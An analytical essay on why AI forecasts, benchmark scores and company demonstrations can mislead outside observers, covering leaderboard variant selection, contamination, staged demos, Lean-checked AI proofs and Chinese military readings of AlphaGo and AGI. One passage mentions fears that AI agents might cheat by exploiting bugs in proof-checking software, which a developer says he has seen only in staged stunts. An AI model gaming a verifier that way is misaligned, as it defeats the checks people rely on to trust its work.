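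Suppose five abilities, each of which somebody would call AGI, arrive in 2025, 2026, 2028, 2032 and 2040. In January 2029, a supporter can cite any of the first three as evidence that the forecast succeeded, while a critic can say it failed because either of the other two has yet to arrive. No likely course of events would settle their disagreement, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from the forecast about what will happen by 2029.

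The predictions of the two Google DeepMind founders in the table present the same difficulty, although neither founder has backed away from his. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, the news site Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%. Hassabis and Legg are predicting different events, so they could agree completely about the technology and still give different years, and an average of their dates would not be an estimate for either event.

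Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" is easier to check, and AI has begun to meet one part of it, working alone for long stretches. According to Anthropic, the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. But the company also reported large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose its own goals. The forecast's deadline is still a few months away.

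Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a more precise prediction. Axios reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at just over 60%. If this doesn't happen, that alone won't prove him wrong, because he allowed a nearly 40% chance that it wouldn't. Scoring such forecasts requires many of them, to check whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

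Critics of AI forecasts can be just as vague. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 was too early. His broad claim that language models "can't reason" is about as hard to test as a claim that AGI has arrived. More specifically, he wrote that models could produce snippets of code but failed when asked for a simple adjustment. Anthropic reports that within two years, models had nearly solved SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether they can fix real bugs in existing software. Kannegieter may still be right about 2027, but one of his main reasons no longer holds.

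### How outsiders did

Forecasters who do not run AI companies have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including specialists in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of those 38 concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

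| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were far from independent, because the same advance in language models drove them all, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For carbon dioxide capture, the superforecasters'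 median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the real amount.

Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Amodei uses much the same method. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he assumes the models' exponential improvement will continue, and put his confidence at 70 or 80 per cent.

Outsiders did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

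The largest error was underestimating AI's progress in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with investments in AI, had correctly predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

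The survey of researchers and the exchange between Schmidt and Marcus both come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores several groups' predictions for the previous 18 months. Todd, a writer on AI, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that researchers were somewhat closer. Mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd chose a period of unusually fast progress, which makes anyone who predicted early dates look more accurate. Most forecasters were also right to expect little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

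Todd includes himself among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, which he says split the difference between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Other outsiders have also come to expect faster progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, about a survey of April and May 2026, reports that in nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. People embarrassed by underestimating something can overcorrect, so these newer forecasts also need to be scored for accuracy.

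### Does money make forecasts too early?

AI executives profit when people believe that powerful AI is close, and the two predictions they clearly missed both set dates that were too early. Academics without AI companies have made worse mistakes of the same kind, so the profit motive may not be the cause. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes both predictions. It lists failed and undecided forecasts but no successful ones, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

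The industry also attracts people who already expected fast progress. Amodei says he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic noticed in 2019 and 2020 that models improved steadily with more computing power and data, and forecast that this would continue. They believed this before they had a company to promote. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would have little reason to found an AI company, so executives would probably give earlier dates than outsiders even without a financial incentive.

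Executives know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform. This knowledge also makes their predicted dates earlier than other people's, but more accurate. If an executive predicts 2027, an outsider predicts 2035 and the event happens in 2028, the outsider's error accounts for seven of the eight years between them. An analyst who had attributed the whole gap to the executive's bias would have adopted the less accurate date.

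Bold predictions also spread more widely than cautious ones. Headlines left out Musk's "within two years", and Fortune's caption left out Amodei's "may", so a record compiled from press reports will make executives look rasher than they were. A fairer test would ask executives and outsiders, at the same time, the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. The 2026 survey's panel already includes industry leaders, academics and superforecasters, so its organisers could compare the groups' predictions.

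Statements about the present are better evidence that self-interest matters, because optimism about the future cannot explain them. Amodei's inside knowledge should have made him more accurate than an outsider when he called his forecast "absolutely true", but by Redwood's estimate the real share was well below what he claimed. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" was also higher than his company's figure that month. Both men were speaking off the cuff. Redwood's author puts much more trust in precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents, which go through more checks that could catch a false claim, and the figure Anthropic published that May was lower than Cherny's.

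## How can benchmark scores and demonstrations mislead an outside observer?

Companies check the figures in their formal documents more carefully than their executives' remarks, but even an accurate figure can mislead. A benchmark score depends on which version of a model was tested, how many versions the company tried, how much computing went into each answer, and whether the questions were in the model's training data. Outside readers usually don't have this information, though the company does. The best-documented cases date from 2023 to 2025, and current models score far higher than the models in those cases. The same problems came up again in 2026, mostly in mathematics.

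### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. By early 2025 journalists and companies treated the Arena as the main public ranking of AI models.

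*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. It found that the Arena let a few companies test several variants of a model under disguised names and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Publishing only the best variant's score inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Each score contains random error because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the variant with the highest score probably had good luck. To measure this luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points if they are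 the usual 95% margins. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected luck in the best score grows with the number of variants.

| Variants tested | Expected luck in the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 28 |

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of contests, which users would hardly notice, but it can lift a model past several rivals on the leaderboard. The gain from trying more variants grows slowly, so an analyst who knows that a company tried dozens, but not whether it was 27 or 100, will be off by only about six points, a much smaller error than assuming there was just one.

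Variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, on top of the 11 points of random error. The combined standard deviation is then about 19 points, and the best of 27 variants scores about 37 points above the average, with about 24 of those points due to quality and 13 due to luck.

The public benefits from the 24 points only if the company releases the variant that scored them. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that Meta admitted publicising scores for a different version of its model from the one it gave developers. A foreign laboratory that downloaded Llama 4 to check the leaderboard would therefore have tested a different model from the one listed there.

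Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can tell how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores. Their simulations don't settle the question, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another gives about 50 points from twenty. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best score from several variants.

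Private testing can also make progress look faster than it is. Google took first place in the Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day. A foreign observer might have counted three advances in a week. Singh and colleagues think a company would be unlikely to top the ranking twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once.

### Questions the model has already seen

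Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. The coding benchmark SWE-bench is vulnerable to this because its tasks are bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, and those fixes may be in the training data.

Training on questions that merely resemble the test has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from the same kind of questions. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. Someone who saw only the ArenaHard results would have thought the model had become far more capable, when it had mostly learned to answer the sort of question Arena users ask.

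This could distort comparisons between the United States and China. The same researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the rankings of that period may have placed them too low relative to closed American models.

Held-out benchmarks are meant to solve the problem by keeping the questions private, but they work only if the company being tested can't see them. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, did not meet this condition. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to all the solutions except those for a set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting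 record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role became public only when the company announced a record score, and that Epoch acknowledged it should have been more open.

OpenAI's access to the solutions does not show that it trained on them. When Epoch later ran its own test of OpenAI's o3 model, o3 solved only about 10% of the problems, which would be a strangely low score for a model that had memorised most of the answers.

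### Extra computing and weaker rivals

OpenAI had announced a much higher score for o3 in December 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, research chief Mark Chen said on a livestream that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, and more of it lets the model reason for longer or try a problem many times.

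Epoch published its 10% figure in April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks. But Chen had mentioned the heavy computing, and OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. GizmoTechGuru reports that Epoch used an updated set of problems and suspected that OpenAI had used more computing or a more powerful "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts.

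The right figure depends on the analyst's question. Epoch's 10% was the better guide to what a customer would get from the released model. But a government that badly wants a few problems solved can pay for a lot of computing, so an analyst asking what the United States could do with o3 in an emergency should have given more weight to the 25%. Company demonstrations can overstate a model's abilities, but independent tests run on a modest budget can also understate them.

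Repeated attempts can raise a score dramatically. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. But this helps a user only if someone can pick out the correct answer. In early 2026 OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research problems for AI. OpenAI wrote that for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and it admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. An observer who missed that disclosure would have credited the model with some of the skill of the people supervising it.

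Companies can also choose flattering comparisons. Chen compared o3's score of 25% with the less than 2% achieved by "all offerings out there". Those offerings were products on sale, while o3 was unreleased and used an unusually large amount of computing. The comparison therefore exaggerated OpenAI's lead over rivals that might have had unreleased models of their own.

A similar dispute followed in February 2025, when critics accused Elon Musk's xAI of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model. One chart showed Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics contest. It included Grok 3's score based on its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, but left out o3-mini-high's score by the same method. When each model had only one attempt per question, o3-mini-high scored higher.

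Leaving out whole benchmarks is harder to spot. If two models are equally good, each should lead on about ten of any 20 tests, and either company can publish only its wins and appear to lead on every test. An outside tester can avoid this by choosing the tests in advance and running every model on them, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did when it retested the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

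### Staged demonstrations

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. The person drew a duck, hid a ball under a cup and played rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini responded at once. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. For the rock, paper, scissors scene, according to Google's written account, they gave Gemini pictures of all three hand positions together and a hint that it was a game. The video's description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but didn't explain that the model had never watched the scene live.

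Gemini could interpret the pictures in its demonstration video, but the video exaggerated its speed and its ability to follow events without help. A military analyst thinking about drones or surveillance would care most about those abilities. Yet an analyst who dismissed the video as a fake would soon have been wrong too, because within about a year both Google and OpenAI offered live conversation about what a phone's camera sees. Regulators can penalise companies for false claims to investors, but it is hard to call a video false when its description admits to some of the editing.

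Some demonstrations that make AI look dangerous are also staged. In 2026 some programmers worried that AI agents might cheat by exploiting bugs in the software that checks mathematical proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone told it to, "only publicity stunts where someone made it *look* as if the agent was sneaky". Breitner develops such software, so he was well placed to notice the trick, unlike most people who saw the demonstrations.

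A demonstration can serve as publicity and still be genuine. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed its announcement of one proof to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found it. The timing shows that OpenAI wanted attention, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Bloom's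 site had listed them as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

The exaggeration seems to have been introduced as the news passed from person to person. Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had posted about the results before Weil, described the problems more carefully as "listed as open". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers then repeated Weil's stronger version. An analyst who traced the claim back to Sellke would have got much closer to the truth, and could have asked Bloom about the rest.

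Some critics then overcorrected. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". Finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is a useful skill, though a lesser one than solving the problems. Within months, however, an OpenAI model did produce original mathematics. In May 2026 an internal model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it.

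It is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one, and companies aren't the only ones to do so. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that an AI had solved Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Google DeepMind's researchers were more careful the following month, reporting old solutions to nine problems separately from new solutions to four.

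### Proofs that anyone can check

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem about how many steps it takes to walk between the corners of a many-dimensional shape. Sophie Huiberts, a specialist in the field, accepted it at once. She wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she believed the result without having read the proof, because OpenAI had supplied a "Lean certificate" with it.

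Lean is a proof assistant introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code that Lean can verify. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Readers needed somebody who knew the literature to assess Weil's announcement, but anyone can download the file for the Hirsch proof and run the check, including a Chinese or Russian government laboratory that trusts neither OpenAI nor the United States.

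The fullest example of such checking followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no paper to read, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

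- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The formal statement needs this attention because Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written in code. If a company made a small error in translating a famous problem into code, it could obtain a valid proof of something easier. Huiberts's trust in the Hirsch certificate therefore depended partly on the assumption that OpenAI had stated the conjecture correctly. An expert can check that without reading the whole proof.

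Using several independently written checkers guards against errors in the checking software, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner describes a 2026 spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models had become good at finding them. He has also built a checker that is formally proven correct.

Not every result in OpenAI's releases has this protection. In October 2026 the company published papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A newspaper reader would have seen a single total, but an analyst could have split it into about 156 results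 with certificates and 216 that still needed checking.

### What a proof leaves open

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true but not who or what found the proof, since the file would pass the same checks if a human mathematician had written it. Some releases are too large for human authorship to be plausible, because no team could type 17 million lines of formal proof in a few months. For a single short result, however, an analyst has to take the company's word that an AI did the work, and AI companies employ excellent mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI.

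An estimate of what a state could do with a model depends heavily on how much human help the model needs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A state with access to the model could produce such results in bulk if one prompt is enough, but if the model needs months with a leading specialist, the number of specialists limits what the state can do.

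A proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, it didn't give a number of failures, though its researcher Noam Brown wrote, "And yes we did try other major problems without success," as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For the October release, OpenAI reported trying about 4,000 problems. The 372 results therefore amount to a success rate of 9%, or 6% counting only the problems that OpenAI considers fully solved. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%, though the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

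Counting these failures raises the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is trivial for a government, so leaving out the failures would hardly affect an intelligence estimate in this case.

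The August figures are harder to use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution, which would make the total ten times as high, and asked how often OpenAI had spent the money and got nothing. OpenAI's disclosures also varied between releases, and *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports what was missing in November.

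| OpenAI release in 2026 | Lean certificates | Computing | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, ten results | All ten | About $2,000 | Not published |
| October, 372 problems | 42% | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | Published for ten |
| November, Hirsch conjecture | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A proof doesn't show what else the model can do. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, so a model can try many times and keep what works. A computer can't check a missile design or a plan for a military campaign in the same way. Even within mathematics, a celebrated result may have little practical use. Huiberts notes that the simplest shape in the Hirsch disproof has 10 to the power of 10^19 dimensions, and that the software people use to solve the related optimisation problems doesn't work the way the conjecture assumes.

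Mathematicians have already asked companies for much of the missing information. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton received over 600 replies when it consulted them. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and cost, and the number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve. It also urges them not to use mathematical results as marketing. For a benchmark score, a foreign analyst needs the company to disclose:

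- which version of the model took the test, and whether customers can use it
- how many variants and attempts the company tried, and how it chose among them
- the computing, tools and human help behind each answer, for rival models as well as its own
- whether the company or the model could have seen the questions or answers beforehand
- which other benchmarks the company ran, with the results
- the margin of error

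## How have Chinese officials and analysts read American AI claims?

A company's disclosures matter less when everyone can watch the result. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. AlphaGo's skill was real, so Chinese officials who took it seriously had not fallen for hype. But they still had to decide what a Go program meant for American power, and some inferred a great deal from its victories.

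### A board game as military intelligence

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars, but *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) argues that it drew its lessons about AI from AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at Go. After the match, the PLA held high-level seminars on AlphaGo, and some of its strategists concluded that AI could play an integral part in command decisions. Kania's longer report, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), quotes a Chinese commentary that likens the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

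That comparison overrates the machine, because both Go players see every stone and the rules never change, while a commander sees only part of what the enemy is doing. Kania noticed a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in the PLA, though she also found writers who warned that AI was not all-powerful. In this case the claim was true, but its readers exaggerated what it meant.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. It identifies a 2016 analysis of how AlphaGo worked, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, as the most cited and most downloaded. In another article that year, Hu argued that China could still catch up in older military technology by buying equipment and taking time, but might never recover from falling behind in AI, "because war may not give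 you time to catch up."

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao tried to measure AlphaGo's effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison series from cases the event did not affect, weighted to match the real series before the event. The gap between the two series afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI. However, the method cannot easily separate AlphaGo's effect from other influences on Chinese military AI at about the same time, such as the two AI strategy papers the White House published in October 2016.

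Xiao also read what the researchers had written, and says they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). The researchers credited the American state with a program that a company had built, largely in Britain.

This was a reasonable guess about the future, though not about 2016. The American government can buy what American companies make, and Patell and Guest point to Pentagon awards of up to $200 million in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the PLA is meant to benefit from private research, and Chinese analysts may have assumed the United States worked in much the same way. An analyst who makes this assumption will turn a company's exaggeration of its product into an overestimate of American military power.

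### Was AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment"?

Many writers compare AlphaGo's effect on China to that of Sputnik, the first satellite, whose launch by the Soviet Union in 1957 shocked the United States into a much larger space programme. They say AlphaGo led to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, which aimed for a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030.

The story rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised on the plan used the phrase "Sputnik moment". Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* also cites two professors, whom it does not name, as saying that the Go defeats had played a role. Both accounts come from one New York Times article, which *The US Factor* cites for the same point. The professors were well placed to know, but people who work on AI benefit when a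 government believes it must spend more on AI.

Chinese planning for AI had begun before Lee's match. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* notes that AI was already the eleventh item in the government's 2015 "Internet Plus" policy. That same year, according to Kania, the head of the search company Baidu began calling for a national "China Brain" project. The PLA was meanwhile studying the Pentagon's Third Offset, a strategy for keeping America's military lead through AI and related technologies. One common myth about Chinese AI, according to Ding, is that the 2017 plan was the starting point.

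| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The US defence secretary announces the Third Offset |
| 2015 | AI appears as a minor item in "Internet Plus"; Baidu's chief proposes a "China Brain" |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 research "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its AI strategy papers |
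| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national AI plan |

The list of national research megaprojects doesn't fit either version of the story well. Officials left AI off it four months after Lee lost, which they would hardly have done if his defeat had made them reconsider everything at once. But they added AI within a year of the match, so something had raised its standing. By then they had seen both AlphaGo and the White House papers, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the 2017 plan, since DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's completion date as 8 July, about six weeks after his match.

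The plan's contents also suggest that foreign competition was only one motive. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa. He argues that Chinese leaders cared mainly about problems at home, such as the rising cost of health care in an ageing country. Triolo and Webster see in the plan the influence of the science ministry, which was losing power and tied AI to nearly all its other programmes. On this evidence, AlphaGo probably helped speed up or enlarge a plan that China would have produced anyway.

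The plan was not the "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" that Altman described to American intelligence officials that summer. The AI 2.0 megaproject began as a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Fudan University reports that the science ministry commissioned the Academy to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. Pan (2016) made the public case for the idea in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. He discussed AlphaGo at some length, but he wanted AI for cities, factories, hospitals and vehicles. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence "in the next 60 years". An American analyst who had read Pan's article, which was in English, would have had good reason to doubt Altman.

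### Chinese sources with something to sell

American claims reach Chinese leaders partly through Chinese writers, who have interests of their own. *The US Factor* opens with a warning from Wang Li that America is trying to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. Baidu would have gained from a national AI project, and in 2017 the government put it in charge of a new deep learning laboratory. Kania thinks such lobbying may have influenced the government's later policies.

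The 140 articles are a biased sample of Chinese opinion, because most of the writers belonged to military institutes, universities and companies, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The writers generally admired American AI and worried about closing the gap. Meanwhile, politicians and former officials in Washington warned that China had already won or soon would. Both groups thought their own country was in danger of losing, and both could use that fear to ask for money.

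Nearly all of the 140 articles urged China to hurry, but a few Chinese authors disagreed. In one of the exceptions, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on "a vague understanding of AI prospects" would harm the PLA's modernisation.

### AGI in the army's newspaper

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought American talk of AGI to a much wider audience. The most striking Chinese military response was *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, on 21 January 2025. Hu Xiaofeng, who had also written about AlphaGo, was a professor who had held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The article came out on the day Trump announced Stargate, so it cannot have been a response to that announcement.

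Rong and Hu begin by noting that many people think today's language models will only improve existing weapons, and they recall that cyberweapons once raised great hopes that now look exaggerated. They then argue that AGI is different, mainly because it would speed up science and technology as a whole. They doubt that it would make war less likely. AGI might reduce miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident, and if it favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first.

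They also describe a problem intelligence analysts face. Because nobody has practical experience of AGI in war, they write, accurate assessment is difficult and it is easy "to overestimate adversary capabilities". Yet they end by telling readers to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI. According to Kania, the PLA had a similar fear of a "technological surprise attack" in the 2010s.

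The article names no AI company or executive. It relies on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, an experiment in which language models played war games, and other academic work. Rong and Hu were evidently following the Western debate about AGI, but nothing in the article shows that they believed any company's forecast, and they give no date for AGI's arrival. In a note beside the article, the editor was more doubtful, writing that people who think they have covered 90% of the distance to general AI may find they have barely covered 10%.

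The article also seems to have had little effect. Its translator, who thinks Western analysts have neglected it, found no visible follow-up in PLA writing, which turned instead to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. Procurement notices fit this description. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools in six months, though the platform it searched carries about 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that the PLA was already seeking AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting in 2023 and 2024, before the article appeared.

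### "Immortality and enlightenment"

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to government officials, treats American AGI talk as a kind of faith. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares it to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. He writes that Americans expect a large model to have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become godlike, and that they hope this will happen in America before it happens in China. He describes Chinese companies as more like skilled craftsmen, making AI for mines, ports and hospitals and earning money from customers instead of telling stories to investors.

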